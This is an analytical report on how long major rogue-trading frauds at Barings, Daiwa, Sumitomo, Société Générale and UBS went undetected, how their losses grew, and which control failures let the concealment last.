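# How long rogue traders went undetected, and how their losses grew

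## How the undetected period is measured

A rogue trader is an employee who takes market positions beyond their authority and hides them from their employer, usually a bank. The public usually learns of the trading only when the loss is too large for the employer to absorb quietly. Nick Leeson's trading in Singapore lost £827 million between 1992 and 1995 and brought down Barings, Britain's oldest merchant bank. Jérôme Kerviel's trading cost the French bank Société Générale €4.9 billion in January 2008, and Kweku Adoboli's cost the Swiss bank UBS $2.3 billion in September 2011.

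Rogue traders conceal what they do, unlike traders who merely lose a lot of money or who break the rules with their bosses' knowledge. *Whale Watching on the Trading Floor* (Rafeld, Fritz-Morgenthal and Posch, 2019) describes them as people engaged in "excessive, unauthorized and often concealed market transactions", but only concealed transactions count when measuring how long trading went undetected. For Kerviel, these are the positions he carried overnight behind fictitious trades. His intraday bets on the direction of the market were also unauthorized, but they are excluded because his manager knew about and tolerated them, as the bank's inspectors found in Société Générale's *Mission Green* (2008).

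Rafeld and colleagues report that the typical rogue trader went undetected for more than two and a half years. Any such figure depends on when the researcher decides the concealment began and ended, and in the UBS case that decision changes the figure by a factor of nearly ten.

### Positions, margin and the people who check them

A position is a commitment in a market. A buyer's position is long and gains if the price rises, while a seller's is short and gains if it falls. Most of the trades that caused banks to collapse were in futures, which Fastmarkets' *Commodity futures contracts* defines as standardised, legally binding agreements to buy or sell an asset at a fixed price on a future date. Because delivery happens later, a trader can sell an asset he does not own.

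He also doesn't have to pay the full price. He puts down a deposit, called margin, with the exchange's clearing house, which is the buyer to every seller and the seller to every buyer. Each day the clearing house revalues every contract at the current price, which is called marking to market, and collects cash from whoever has lost. The Independent reported that on the Singapore exchange where Leeson traded, the deposit on one contract in the Nikkei index of Japanese shares was ¥625,000, the balance could not fall below ¥500,000, and a trader had 24 hours to meet a call for more. Prices in the case study *Not Just One Man* imply that one contract represented about ¥9.1 million of shares in late January 1995. The deposit was therefore about 7 per cent of the contract's value, and a fall of about 1.4 per cent in the index was enough to trigger a call.

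When a trader secretly sells options, his first hidden loss may come months after his first hidden trade. An option gives its buyer the right, but not the obligation, to buy (a call) or sell (a put) at a fixed price. The seller receives a fee, the premium, at the start and carries the risk from then on. The premium is the most he can earn, while his loss keeps growing for as long as the price keeps moving against him.

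Banks divide the work of trading so that traders don't keep the records of their own bets. The front office trades. The back office records, confirms and settles the trades, and reconciles them with the details sent by the bank's counterparties (the firms on the other side of each deal). The middle office sits between the two. At Société Générale, its staff entered trades on the traders' behalf and made the first checks on earnings and position sizes. Leeson ran trading and the back office in Singapore at the same time, which *Not Just One Man* compares to letting a cashier bank the day's takings without anyone checking the sum against the receipts. This gave him unusual latitude, meaning everything an agent can do without prior approval, including his control over the records others use to judge him.

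No trader controls every record. The Association of Corporate Treasurers points out that a firm's counterparties can still see trades hidden inside the firm, and that a losing trade must eventually be settled in cash.

### Exposure, hidden loss and close-out loss

In an invented example, a trader buys 1,000 futures contracts on a share index without permission. The index stands at 20,000 and each contract is worth €10 per index point, so his position is worth €200 million. He enters a fictitious sale of the same size in the bank's books, so his net position appears to be zero. When the index falls, he buys 1,000 more contracts in the hope of a rebound, but it falls again. The bank finds out when the index is at 19,000 and starts to sell. Its selling pushes the price down further, and it gets an average of 18,700.

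| Moment | Index | Contracts | Exposure | True cumulative loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First purchase | 20,000 | 1,000 | €200m | nil |
| First fall | 19,400 | 1,000 | €194m | €6m |
| Second purchase | 19,400 | 2,000 | €388m | €6m |
| Discovery | 19,000 | 2,000 | €380m | €14m |
| All contracts sold | 18,700 | none | nil | €20m |

Exposure is the face value of the hidden positions. On the first day it is €200 million and the trader has lost nothing, so exposure alone does not show the damage. The hidden loss is the cumulative loss, realised or at market prices, that is missing from the firm's books on a given date. It is €6 million after the first fall and €14 million on the day of discovery. None of the €14 million appears in the books, but by then the clearing house has collected that amount in cash. The close-out loss is the further €6 million the bank loses while selling the positions.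 After the Société Générale affair, Britain's regulator advised firms to look into large gaps between their own valuations and their margin calls, according to *FSA market watch letter focuses on market abuse controls*.

Published totals often combine the loss hidden before discovery with the loss from closing the positions afterwards. Société Générale discovered Kerviel's €49 billion long position on 20 January 2008, sold it over the next three days and lost €6.4 billion. Part of that loss arose before anyone else knew of the position and part arose during the sale, but the bank's inspectors gave a single figure for both in their summary. UBS likewise calculated its $2.3 billion loss only after closing Adoboli's positions. The two losses can be separated for Barings, though only from a secondary source. Human Factors 101's *Barings Bank* gives £827 million at the collapse and £927 million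 once all the positions were closed, so closing them cost £100 million.

A rogue trader can also hide a profit. On 31 December 2007, Kerviel's concealed trades were almost €1.5 billion in profit, which reduced the bank's eventual net loss to €4.9 billion. Anyone searching the bank's books for a hidden loss that day would have found none, although he had been concealing trades for two and a half years.

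### Where the clock starts and stops

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *OPE25 Standardised approach*, part of the international rules on bank capital, classes unauthorised trading as internal fraud. For every such event, a bank must collect three dates: when it happened or first began (only "where available"), when the bank became aware of it, and when the loss entered the accounts. The loss figures used to calculate capital follow the accounting date, so they don't show how long the event stayed hidden.

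The start of the undetected period is hard to fix because it could be the opening of the account, the first unauthorised trade in it or the first sizeable loss. For Barings, the choice changes the length of the period by less than three months. Leeson opened account 88888, where he hid his trades, on 3 July 1992, and it had lost S$8.8 million by the end of September, according to *Collapse of Barings*, a reference page from Singapore's National Library Board. For Société Générale, the choice makes a difference of years. Kerviel's hidden positions were at most €15 million between June 2005 and February 2006, and at most €135 million after that. In late January 2007 he began to build a far larger position, which had reached €28 billion by the end of June.

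The UBS case shows how much the measured period depends on the start date. The Financial Services Authority (FSA), then Britain's financial regulator, fined the bank for failings in a "Relevant Period" of three and a half months, from 1 June to 14 September 2011. But the FSA's *Final Notice* (2012) also lists, among the aggravating factors, that investigators found unauthorised trading and consistent use of concealment from December 2008. Counted from then, the case lasted two years and nine months.

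Both figures are sound, but they suit different purposes. The Relevant Period, the shorter of the two, is the right one for measuring how the loss grew. It covers the months for which the FSA held the bank in breach of its rules, and the loss arose in those same months; the earlier hidden trading was on a much smaller scale. The $2.3 billion loss averages roughly $660 million a month over that period. Over the whole concealment it averages $70 million a month, but UBS probably never lost money at that rate in any month. The longer period shows how long the bank's controls failed to catch false entries. Rafeld and colleagues evidently used it, since they give "~3" years for UBS.

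This report distinguishes the detection lag from the large-position phase. The detection lag runs from the first concealed unauthorised act to the day the employer understood what had happened. The large-position phase is the later part of the concealment, when the hidden positions were big enough to threaten the firm. When it began is always partly a matter of judgement. Société Générale's inspectors date the build-up of Kerviel's positions from late January 2007 and call the positions "massive" from March, so his large-position phase lasted ten to twelve months, within a detection lag of about two years and seven months.

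The earliest possible end date is the date of the first query that got no proper answer. The Independent reported that an official of the Singapore exchange who had failed to get a satisfactory explanation wrote to a senior Barings manager in Asia on 11 January 1995. Within a week or two, the auditors had found a $75 million shortfall that they could not account for. When the letter was sent, six days before the Kobe earthquake, account 88888 held no net position in Nikkei futures. By 22 February, the day before Leeson fled, it held more than 60,000 contracts. An early query is a poor end date because the concealment can continue after it, but it does show how long the employer had the evidence.

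Discovery is the better end date, though people dispute when it happened. Ron Baker, who had headed Barings' financial products group, told a parliamentary committee that senior management had known of the fraud since early January 1995, according to the South China Morning Post. Baker had reason to blame his superiors, since he had been responsible for Leeson's trading. But the inspectors Singapore appointed also doubted the managers' claims not to have known, and The Independent quoted their view that one senior figure "clearly had an interest in concealing" the larger losses. If Baker was right, the detection lag of some two years and seven months shrinks by only about seven weeks, but the loss at discovery is far smaller, because the cumulative loss was £208 million at the end of 1994, a quarter of what it became.

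The last stage is the disclosure lag, the time from the employer's discovery to the day regulators, victims or the public were told. UBS notified the police and two regulators promptly. Société Générale told the financial markets on 24 January 2008, four days after discovering the affair, and sold the trader's positions during those four days.

### Where the dates come from

The cases with known dates are a skewed sample. The textbook chapter *Rogue Trading* notes that the cases that reach the press are usually those whose losses the bank could not hide. Concealments that staff catch in the first week mostly stay in banks' own files, where the Basel rules require a record of any loss above €20,000. The published detection times therefore come from the worst cases, and the average hidden trade may well be found much sooner. Trades that nobody ever found, because they made money or broke even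 before the trader closed them, appear in neither the press nor the banks' files.

The fullest sources on the disasters themselves are inquiry reports, which depend on whom the investigators could question. The British inquiry into Barings, under the Bank of England's Board of Banking Supervision, could not get all the documents it wanted from Singapore. Leeson declined to take part and disputed its conclusions through his solicitors. The Chancellor, Kenneth Clarke, told Parliament that the board could not establish whether Leeson had acted alone (Hansard, 1995). The Singapore inspectors accused the British board of deliberate obstruction, according to The Independent. *'The Old Lady and the Alchemist' or 'The Collapse of Barings'* also questions the board's motives, and is scathing about its report for sparing the Bank of England, whose Governor chaired the board. That criticism goes a little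 far, since Clarke listed an error of judgement and a lack of rigour among the board's findings on the Bank. These problems have little effect on estimates of the loss at each year end, which can be worked out from trading records, but they matter a great deal for establishing who knew what in January 1995.

Société Générale's report was written by the bank's own inspectors, who acknowledged several gaps. They could not question the trading assistant they suspected of collusion, because of the criminal investigation, or Kerviel's former manager, because he had left the bank. They did not review every call and e-mail from 2005 to 2008, and they could not reconcile the positions in individual shares, where Kerviel made most of his hidden trades in 2005 and 2006. The January 2008 figures are therefore solid, but the start date of June 2005 is best read as "no later than June 2005". Investigators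 may miss an earlier false entry but are unlikely to invent one, so errors in the start date nearly always make the measured undetected period too short.

A regulator's notice gives precise dates, but it sets out a case against the employer, and the case is often settled. UBS settled early and got 30 per cent off its fine, so no tribunal tested the findings. Those findings were based on an investigation that UBS had commissioned at the regulators' request and that concentrated on the summer of 2011. Notices can also contain small errors. For example, the FSA dated an earlier fine on UBS to 5 August 2009 in one paragraph and to November 2009 in another.

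Court findings are the most authoritative source, but they cover the fewest details. Leeson pleaded guilty to two counts, deceiving the bank's auditors and cheating the Singapore exchange (Caproasia, 2015), so the court had little reason to work out when the hidden trading began. A London jury convicted Adoboli of two counts of fraud by abuse of position and acquitted him of four counts of false accounting. The verdict establishes the fraud, but the dates of the false entries have to come from the FSA.

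The remaining source is the traders' own memoirs and interviews. Traders are often the only witnesses to their first hidden trade, and they have good reason to make it look innocent. According to Next Finance, Leeson has said that he opened account 88888 to correct a mistake by an inexperienced member of his team, and the National Library Board gives much the same origin. That may be true, but there is a date from Barings' systems that does not depend on his word. Around 8 July 1992, five days after the account opened, a consultant removed it from the daily reports to London at Leeson's request.

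## Daiwa and Sumitomo, 1983–1996

Toshihide Iguchi, a bond trader at the New York branch of the Japanese bank Daiwa, hid his losses for eleven years. Yasuo Hamanaka, the chief copper trader of the Japanese trading company Sumitomo, hid his for about ten. Leeson went undetected for two years and seven months. Iguchi lost about $1.1 billion and Hamanaka $2.6 billion. These losses are of the same order as those at Barings and UBS, so the two men are unusual mainly for how long they hid them.

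### Iguchi's first loss

Iguchi joined Daiwa in New York in 1976 as an administrative clerk and volunteered to work as a trader in 1984, according to the *Daiwa Bank Time-Line*. He traded US Treasury securities, and Time's *A Blown Billion* reports that he still kept the books after he began trading. He also ran the custody department, which looked after securities belonging to customers and to the bank itself. From 1986 he headed the branch's Treasury bond operations.

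In September 1995, Daiwa put Iguchi's first loss at $200,000 (Los Angeles Times, 1995). The Trade, a magazine whose reporter met Iguchi while he was promoting his memoir in Hong Kong, gives $70,000. Daiwa's figure dates from much closer to the events, but the bank knew little beyond what Iguchi had told it, so both figures probably come from him.

He seems to have given two different starting years as well. The Federal Reserve (1995), America's central bank and one of the branch's supervisors, brought charges against Daiwa in which the losses run from 1984 to the middle of 1995. It took those dates from his written confession. The Osaka District Court, which later heard a lawsuit by Daiwa's shareholders, settled on June 1984, according to Yamada, in *The Daiwa Bank Case*, a translated summary of the judgment. Yet Iguchi spoke of a twelve-year period when he pleaded guilty in October 1995,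 as the Los Angeles Times (1995) reported, and Winn, in *Rogue bankers are not criminals, says trader who lost US$1.1b*, gives twelve years as the span covered by the memoir. American regulators also chose 1983 in a joint statement, the FDIC's *Regulators Terminate the U.S. Operations of Daiwa Bank, Ltd. Japan* (1995). (The FDIC insures bank deposits.)

The earliest date that doesn't depend on Iguchi's own account is November 1986, because American prosecutors later charged the bank with forging a custody statement for that month. Counted from June 1984, the detection lag is eleven years and one month. A start in 1983 would add six to eighteen months.

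### Where the cash came from

Iguchi covered his trading losses by selling securities from accounts in his custody, some belonging to Daiwa and some to its customers. He falsified the branch's records to show that the securities were still there. Prosecutors valued the customers' securities he sold at $377 million. The total was $1.1 billion, so the bank's own securities must have made up the other $720 million or so.

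The sales also created a running cost, because the owners still expected interest on the sold bonds and Iguchi would have had to find that money too. At an illustrative interest rate of 7 per cent, a $500 million shortfall costs $35 million a year, 175 times the first loss of $200,000, even if the trader makes no more bad trades.

The only surviving figure for the hidden loss between 1984 and 1995 comes from the Osaka lawsuit. The court would not hold Kenji Yasui, a former manager of the New York branch, liable for losses that existed before he took the job, so it had to calculate them. Yamada puts them at $530 million, but he also gives $530 million as the damages Yasui had to pay. Together these make $1.06 billion, so if the total loss was closer to $1.1 billion, one of the two amounts should be about $570 million.

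Yamada gives no date for Yasui's appointment, but the judgment implies that he took over the branch before about November 1992. The court held a different manager, Yamaji, responsible for misleading American examiners there around that time, when Yasui appears to have already moved on to oversee the bank's US business. About half of the final loss already existed when Yasui took over. No source lists Iguchi's open positions, so his large-position phase can't be dated from exposure. Judged by the hidden loss, the danger to the bank was serious for at least the last two years and eight months.

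Daiwa calculated the final total by comparing two records of the Treasury securities it kept at another New York bank, Bankers Trust. The statement Iguchi had submitted showed $4.6 billion, but when Daiwa asked Bankers Trust directly, the figure was $3.5 billion, The Independent reported. Iguchi's lawyer, Leonard Joy, told reporters that his client had lost much less, around $650 million. Joy had good reason to make the loss look small, but the two figures may also measure different things. Daiwa's figure includes every missing security, even any that Iguchi sold to pay interest on the others, while Joy may have counted only the trading losses.

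### A check that took three days

For at least eight and a half years, the branch's custody records disagreed with those of Bankers Trust, and anyone at Daiwa could have discovered this by asking Bankers Trust. The Osaka court listed the chances to ask: monthly branch inspections, ad hoc visits by internal auditors, a bi-annual inspection, and an audit by outside accountants every three years. Each time, the inspectors relied on a balance that had passed through Daiwa's own custody staff, whom Iguchi managed. The court called direct confirmation the most effective way to control the risk and found the failure to obtain it grossly negligent. After Daiwa's president received Iguchi's confession, he sent an executive to New York, who confirmed during a three-day visit that the securities were missing.

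ExpertFile's *Toshihide Iguchi*, a profile promoting him as a speaker, puts the number of audits and examinations he escaped at 179. The figure comes from an interested party but isn't absurd, since monthly inspections alone would have come to 133 between June 1984 and July 1995.

American examiners twice came close to uncovering the losses. In November 1992, the Federal Reserve and New York State criticised the branch's poor internal controls. Branch managers had moved the traders to a different office while the examiners were there. The regulators criticised the controls again in November 1993, and Iguchi and other officials then led them to believe that he no longer ran both trading and custody, although he still controlled custody and some of the trading. The Los Angeles Times' *Greenspan Admits Missing Daiwa ‘Clues’* reports that the Federal Reserve's chairman, Alan Greenspan, later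 told senators that "there were some clues that were missed". Had the examiners gone to Bankers Trust in November 1993, they would have ended the concealment some twenty months sooner, although most of the loss had probably arisen by then.

It is unclear whether anyone at Daiwa knew of the losses before Iguchi confessed. The Federal Reserve alleged that the bank knew "by at least July 1995", which leaves open whether it knew earlier. Iguchi's account suggests that executives did not know. The Los Angeles Times' *Jailed Trader Writes Tell-All Book* reports that in his Japanese memoir he claims he regularly made unauthorised trades of $100 million by telephone in front of executives who barely spoke English and knew little about trading.

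### Daiwa's disclosure lag

Iguchi ended the concealment himself by writing to Daiwa's president, Akira Fujita. The Los Angeles Times dates the letter 13 July 1995. American prosecutors alleged that Fujita received it on 21 July, according to American Banker's *Daiwa Said to Cover Up $1B Trading Loss*, but the Osaka court and the regulators' joint statement give 24 July. Daiwa told the Federal Reserve on 18 September, 56 days later if the letter arrived on 24 July.

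American rules gave a foreign bank 30 days to report a suspected crime. Yamada summarises the Osaka judgment and the American charges, which describe what Daiwa did in that time. The dates of the false documents are approximate.

| Date in 1995 | Days since 24 July | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 28–30 July | 4–6 | A Daiwa executive confirms in New York that securities are missing |
| 1 August | 8 | Daiwa makes false custody statements for two of its trust divisions |
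| 8 August | 15 | Fujita tells a senior official of Japan's Ministry of Finance |
| 15 August | 22 | Daiwa forges the July statement from Bankers Trust |
| 23 August | 30 | The American reporting deadline passes |
| 25 August | 32 | Daiwa first contacts American lawyers, through a Japanese firm |
| 31 August | 38 | Daiwa issues false orders to transfer $600 million of Treasury securities |
| 7 September | 45 | Daiwa gives a false written reason for that transfer |
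| 18 September | 56 | Daiwa tells the Federal Reserve |

Daiwa took legal advice on American law two days after it broke the reporting rule. The directors argued in court in Osaka that they had followed the Ministry of Finance, whose official had told them it was not a good time to make the matter public. The court found too little evidence that the ministry had ordered them to keep quiet, and ruled that in any case directors have no discretion over whether to obey the law, including foreign law.

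The ministry did not pass the news on to American regulators either, according to FDIC chair Ricki Helfer's testimony to Congress, *Daiwa Bank and the Supervision of Foreign Banks* (1995). The FDIC heard about the losses only on 22 September, from the Federal Reserve, and the public learned of them the following week.

When Iguchi pleaded guilty, he accused at least two senior managers of urging him to keep hiding the losses after he had confessed. Daiwa denied it, but later pleaded guilty to 16 of 24 charges and paid a fine of $340 million, nearly a third of what Iguchi had lost. Regulators also ordered the bank to close its American operations within about 90 days. They based that decision on a long record of deception as well as on the eight weeks.

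Part of that record concerned a separate American subsidiary, Daiwa Bank Trust Company, which had lost about $97 million between 1984 and 1987 on trades that were at least partly unauthorised. Senior managers knew about the losses and helped to move them offshore. Regulators did not learn of the losses until 5 October 1995, a disclosure lag of about eight years. State and federal examiners visited the company ten times between October 1984 and January 1994 without finding the losses.

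### Hamanaka's inherited losses

Sumitomo bought copper and supplied it to cable makers and rod mills, mostly in Asia, and used futures to hedge against price changes. A large futures position was therefore not unusual in its copper business. Hamanaka joined the company in 1970, moved to the copper section in 1973, and by 1975 was involved in both physical copper and futures.

The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates American futures markets, later investigated Sumitomo and settled with it. The CFTC (1998) set out its findings, which Sumitomo neither admitted nor denied, in the order *In the Matter of Sumitomo Corporation*, announced on 11 May of that year. According to the order, Hamanaka became head of the copper team in August 1987. The team lost heavily just before his promotion, partly through his own trades, and in the years after it. Some of the losses came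 from buying and selling copper itself, and the rest from unauthorised futures trades that he and another employee made to win the money back. He kept the unauthorised trades out of Sumitomo's accounting system and recorded them in private notebooks.

*Mr Five Percent*, an article on an investment website, gives a slightly different chronology, placing the promotion in 1986 and tracing the futures losses to a still earlier deal in physical copper that had gone wrong. The CFTC is the better authority on the promotion, since it had the company's cooperation, but it gave no yearly losses and no date for the first hidden trade. The hidden trading went undetected for almost nine years if Hamanaka made that first trade just before August 1987, or for ten or eleven years if he made it in 1985 or 1986.

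### Holding up the copper price

Hamanaka had bought far more copper futures than he had sold, so his hidden loss shrank whenever the price of copper rose. From late 1993 he worked with a newly formed copper merchant in New York to push the price up, under an agreement that let both firms gain from higher prices. Sumitomo agreed to buy copper from the merchant every month at the market price or a fixed minimum, whichever was higher. When the market price exceeded the minimum, the merchant paid Sumitomo 30 per cent of the difference. For example, if the minimum were $2,000 a tonne and the market price $2,700, Sumitomo would receive $210 a tonne.

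By December 1994 the contracts covered 1,194,000 tonnes of copper for delivery between 1994 and 1997. They gave Hamanaka a commercial excuse for enormous purchases, but half of the copper due in 1995 and 1996 went back to the merchant's supplier without ever reaching Sumitomo. He also forged his superiors' signatures on documents that let the merchant trade in Sumitomo's name and on its credit.

In the autumn of 1995 he set out to buy all the copper in the warehouses of the London Metal Exchange (LME), the main market for the metal. By 24 November Sumitomo owned 93 per cent of it through a single broker, and at times that quarter Sumitomo and the merchant together controlled up to 100 per cent. The scarcity pushed the price for immediate delivery more than $300 a tonne above the price for later delivery, and Sumitomo profited by selling or lending copper at the higher price.

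The CFTC set its civil penalty at $125 million, roughly what Sumitomo had gained from the manipulation and about 5 per cent of its eventual loss. The scheme mattered more for supporting the value of the contracts Hamanaka already held than for these profits, and it could do so only as long as he kept buying.

Sumitomo moved Hamanaka out of his job on 8 May 1996. Copper had reached about $2,800 a tonne, and it fell below $2,000 after the company announced his dismissal. In June Sumitomo reported a loss of $1.8 billion, which it later raised to $2.6 billion. Most of the extra $800 million, 44 per cent of the first estimate, came from closing out the remaining position. If all of it had come from a fall of $800 a tonne, that position would have been about a million tonnes. This is a crude estimate, since some of the fall came before the first announcement and some of the extra loss came from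 unwinding the merchant's contracts.

Sumitomo told the CFTC of the losses on 13 June, more than seven months after the regulator began investigating the copper market, according to the CFTC (1996). If the company already understood what had happened by the time it moved Hamanaka, it took about five weeks to disclose the losses, but the delay may have been much shorter.

Sumitomo has always maintained that Hamanaka acted without authority and hid his trades from his superiors. The CFTC declined to decide whether that was true, because the company was liable either way. The private notebooks and forged signatures are strong evidence that he hid a good deal, and a Japanese court sentenced him to eight years in prison. But the same court blamed the company for trusting him because of the profits he showed, and the CFTC found that officials had ignored warnings from the market. In 1991 an American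 copper trader also wrote to the London Metal Exchange (LME) that Hamanaka had asked him to confirm a series of fake trades, according to The Northern Miner's *Collapse of copper price wreaks havoc on LME*. On 12 June 1996, the day before Sumitomo told the CFTC, the LME's chairman still told journalists that he didn't believe anyone had manipulated the market.

### Control over the records

Iguchi's control over the records fits the dates well, because he had it from the start of his trading in 1984 and still had it when he confessed. The Federal Reserve blamed Daiwa for failing to separate trading from record-keeping. The Osaka court was more cautious, because the branch already had written rules separating the front and back offices in June 1984 and the court could not establish exactly how Iguchi got round them. The Federal Reserve has the stronger case, because the branch's managers assured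 it in writing in 1993 that they had separated his duties when they had not.

Helfer's related explanation was that hiding losses usually requires the trader's constant presence, which is why American regulators encourage banks to make every employee take two uninterrupted weeks away. Examiners had criticised Daiwa's trust company for not enforcing this, and Iguchi, at the branch, took few holidays and only several days at a time, Time reported. The Osaka court did not count the lack of compulsory holidays as negligence by the directors. Enforced leave might well have exposed him, but a trader who chooses his own dates can fit two weeks between monthly statements. Asking Bankers Trust directly would have exposed him at any time.

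Control over the records explains less about Sumitomo. Hamanaka ran both the metal and the futures trading from August 1987, but he was already hiding trades before then, while working under someone else. He also could not control what outsiders knew. A writer for Slate attributed his secret dominance of so large a market to British intermediaries and a covert alliance. Those partners and his brokers had their own records, and the 1991 letter shows that at least one trader was willing to talk. Hamanaka lasted as long as he did partly because the people who received the warnings did not act on them.

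Like Iguchi, Leeson controlled both trading and records, but he went undetected for less than a quarter as long. That control made long concealment possible but can't by itself explain why Iguchi's lasted a decade.

### Money to cover the losses

Iguchi had an unusually good source of cash. In eleven years he sold about $1.1 billion of securities from a holding that his records showed as $4.6 billion, so he was nowhere near running out when he confessed. He did not have to ask head office for money, and an inspector would see no trace of the sales without going to Bankers Trust. The sales had begun by November 1986 at the latest, so they can explain nearly all of the time he went undetected.

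The CFTC documented Hamanaka's support of copper prices only from late 1993, more than six years after he became head of the copper team, and made detailed findings only for 1995 and 1996. It believed that the misconduct had gone on for much longer, but did not establish how he had met his losses in the earlier years.

### Slow growth

IPS (1995) calculated that Iguchi lost an average of about $100 million a year, or nearly $400,000 per trading day. According to Time, prosecutors counted 30,000 unauthorised transactions, which makes the average loss on each about $37,000. A price change of 0.04 per cent was enough to lose that much on one of the $100 million trades he describes in his memoir. In *Epilogue to My Billion Dollar Education*, Iguchi rejects the idea that greed drove him and writes that a rogue trader may be trying to minimise the damage. His motives are hard to check, but the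 small average losses are consistent with that account.

However, averages alone are weak evidence that slow growth helped keep a loss hidden, because any billion-dollar loss looks slow if it took eleven years. The evidence has to come from how the loss grew within each case.

Iguchi's loss at Daiwa grew very fast in proportion while it was small, and much more slowly once it was large. It rose from $200,000 in June 1984 to $1.1 billion in July 1995. At a constant rate, it would have doubled every 10.7 months. (Starting from $70,000 shortens this only to 9.5 months.) Doubling every 10.7 months would have brought it to about $140 million in November 1992, but it was already at least $530 million by then, and it took at least another two years and eight months to double. This pattern fits a trader who loses similar sums each year rather than one who doubles his bets after each loss.

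How long Iguchi's cash would last depended on how fast his losses grew. Bankers Trust still held $3.5 billion of securities when Daiwa checked, enough to cover losses of $100 million a year for another 35 years. The judgment is consistent with losses of up to about $210 million a year in the later years, but even at that pace the securities would have lasted more than sixteen years. Had the loss kept doubling every 10.7 months, it would have used up the entire $4.6 billion in 22 months. Because the losses grew slowly, he never had to make a sale large enough to attract attention or look for money outside his own department. Eleven years is therefore a minimum for how long he could have gone undetected, since neither a shortage of cash nor an inspector ended the fraud.

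The dates suggest that Hamanaka's faster pace of trading at Sumitomo helped expose him. He had hidden his trades for at least eight years before he began buying up the LME's copper in late October 1995. The CFTC stepped up its surveillance because the copper price had become volatile, and it was investigating by mid-November at the latest. Sumitomo reported the losses less than eight months after the buying began.

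## Barings, 1992–1995

Nick Leeson traded futures for Barings, so the Singapore exchange's clearing house took his losses in cash every day. Toshihide Iguchi covered eleven years of losses at Daiwa by selling securities in his care, but Leeson had nothing similar to sell, and from early 1994 he needed large sums from Barings in London to pay the clearing house. The bank kept sending money until 23 February 1995, when it could no longer meet the exchange's demands and Leeson fled.

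### The loss at each year end

Kenneth Clarke gave Parliament the British inquiry's figures for the hidden loss in account 88888: more than £20 million at the end of 1993, more than £200 million at the end of 1994 and £827 million after the collapse (Hansard, 1995). Leeson put the 1993 figure at £23 million in The Independent's *How account 88888 sank Britain's oldest bank*. The Reserve Bank of Australia's *Implications of the Barings Collapse for Bank Supervisors* (1995) gives a loss of £185 million for 1994 alone and a final total of £927 million.

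| Date | Cumulative loss | Added since previous date | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 1992 | about £2m | | |
| End of 1993 | £23m | £21m | 3.4 months |
| End of 1994 | £208m | £185m | 3.8 months |
| 27 February 1995 | £827m | £619m | 29 days |
| All positions closed | £927m | £100m | |

The doubling times assume steady growth between the dates, which did not happen. At the end of September 1992 the loss was S$8.8 million, roughly £3 million, so it shrank a little before the end of that year. *Doubling*, Brown and Steenbeek's academic study of Leeson's trading, reports that he recovered all his losses until October 1993. If so, the whole £23 million built up in less than three months, and the doubling time for 1993 means very little. Maitland Chambers' *Barings Plc (In Liquidation) v Coopers & Lybrand (2003)*, a summary of a High Court judgment, instead describes the account as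 consistently loss-making. The court's version is probably more reliable, because some of the evidence for the recoveries comes from Leeson's memoir. In both versions, the account was in serious trouble by early 1994.

Part of the hidden loss came from false profits that Leeson created in other Barings accounts. He altered the prices of some trades to favour those accounts at the expense of account 88888, which made his official trading look profitable and added the same amount to the hidden loss. He estimated his official profits for 1993 at over £10 million, in a year when the hidden loss grew by about £21 million. Some of those profits may have been genuine, but the year-end figures for the hidden loss clearly overstate what he lost in the market.

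Discovery at the end of 1994 would have done Barings serious damage. Its draft accounts showed a profit of £102 million after setting aside the same amount for bonuses, and the £185 million lost that year would have wiped out nine-tenths of the combined total. The Reserve Bank of Australia thought that a loss of that size might not have brought Barings down. The Independent reported evidence that the bank was already technically bankrupt by then, but that is hard to reconcile with its recorded capital of about £350 million.

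Between the year ends, the best guide is the number of contracts traded through the account each month. Brown and Steenbeek, using the Singapore inspectors' figures, give 2,051 in July 1992, a peak of 96,121 in September 1994 and 90,000 in January 1995. But volume is a poor measure of exposure because it counts sales as well as purchases. On 11 January 1995, after months of heavy trading, the account held no net position in Nikkei futures.

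### The cash behind the loss

A futures trader must pay his losses as they occur, even if he hides them from his employer, so his hidden losses can't exceed the cash he can raise.

At first Leeson raised the money for his margin deposits in Singapore. The exchange required his office to collect more margin from its customers than it had to pass on, and he used the difference. That source could grow only as fast as the customers' business, and by early 1994 it was too small, so he began asking Barings' securities company in London for dollars that were not linked to any particular customer. He also sold options to collect the premiums, although the exchange required deposits on those too, and he understated his positions to the exchange so that it would require smaller deposits.

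The cash from London tracked the loss closely. At the end of 1994 it stood at $351 million (about £224 million), and the hidden loss was £208 million. By the collapse it had reached £742 million (Eisenhammer, 1995, *Barings casualties face fines and City blackballing*), and the loss was £827 million. London sent more than half of the money in the last three weeks. Payments that the exchange had made for other Barings companies, and that Leeson's office kept, covered most of the rest of the loss.

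The loss grew roughly elevenfold in 1993 and ninefold in 1994, so the new dollars from London did not make it grow faster in proportion. But it could hardly have reached £208 million without them, since customers' spare margin was already running short when the loss was a tenth of that size.

Leeson gave London a partly true reason for his cash requests. His official job was arbitrage, buying a contract on one exchange and selling the equivalent on the other when their prices differed slightly. The profit on each trade is tiny, so the positions have to be large, and both exchanges require a deposit. Managers in London also seem to have believed that they were lending the money to clients. But Clarke told Parliament that they had apparently lent clients more than £300 million while holding only about £31 million of collateral, and that nobody had checked the requests against known trading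 positions. An arbitrageur's gains on one exchange also offset his losses on the other, so his need for cash should level off when his positions stop growing, but Leeson's kept rising.

Several people could have cut off the money going to Singapore. Britain's banks normally had to notify the Bank of England before taking on an exposure above 25 per cent of their capital, which for Barings would have been around £88 million. A Bank official informally waived that rule for Barings in 1993. In a letter of 4 November 1993 he also allowed the bank and its securities company to count as one business, which removed the limit on lending from one to the other. The inquiry could not determine whether the Bank's slowness in restoring the 25 per cent limit contributed to the collapse. But if the limit had applied to the money going to Singapore, Leeson would have reached it in 1994, when his loss was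 perhaps a tenth of its final size. He might have found cash elsewhere, but he had already turned to London because his other sources were too small.

Barings' internal auditors visited Singapore in the summer of 1994 and considered recommending that someone compare the cash London sent with the margin the exchange had called for. Leeson said this was unnecessary, a senior manager supported him, and the auditors dropped the idea.

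The earliest missed chance to discover the account came at the end of September 1992, when Leeson covered its deficit with a payment from London that did not arrive until the next day. The Singapore subsidiary's outside auditors, Deloitte & Touche, accepted the earlier date without investigating. The High Court found this negligent and held that a proper investigation would have exposed the account. The concealment would then have lasted a few months and cost about £3 million. The court did not hold the auditors liable for losses after April 1994, because by then London had been sending the dollars for so long that Barings should have investigated the payments itself.

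### How doubling works

Doubling means raising the stake after each loss so that a single win recovers all the earlier losses. Suppose a trader bets £1 million at even odds. If he loses, he bets £2 million, then £4 million, and so on until he wins. Whenever the win comes, he ends up £1 million ahead.
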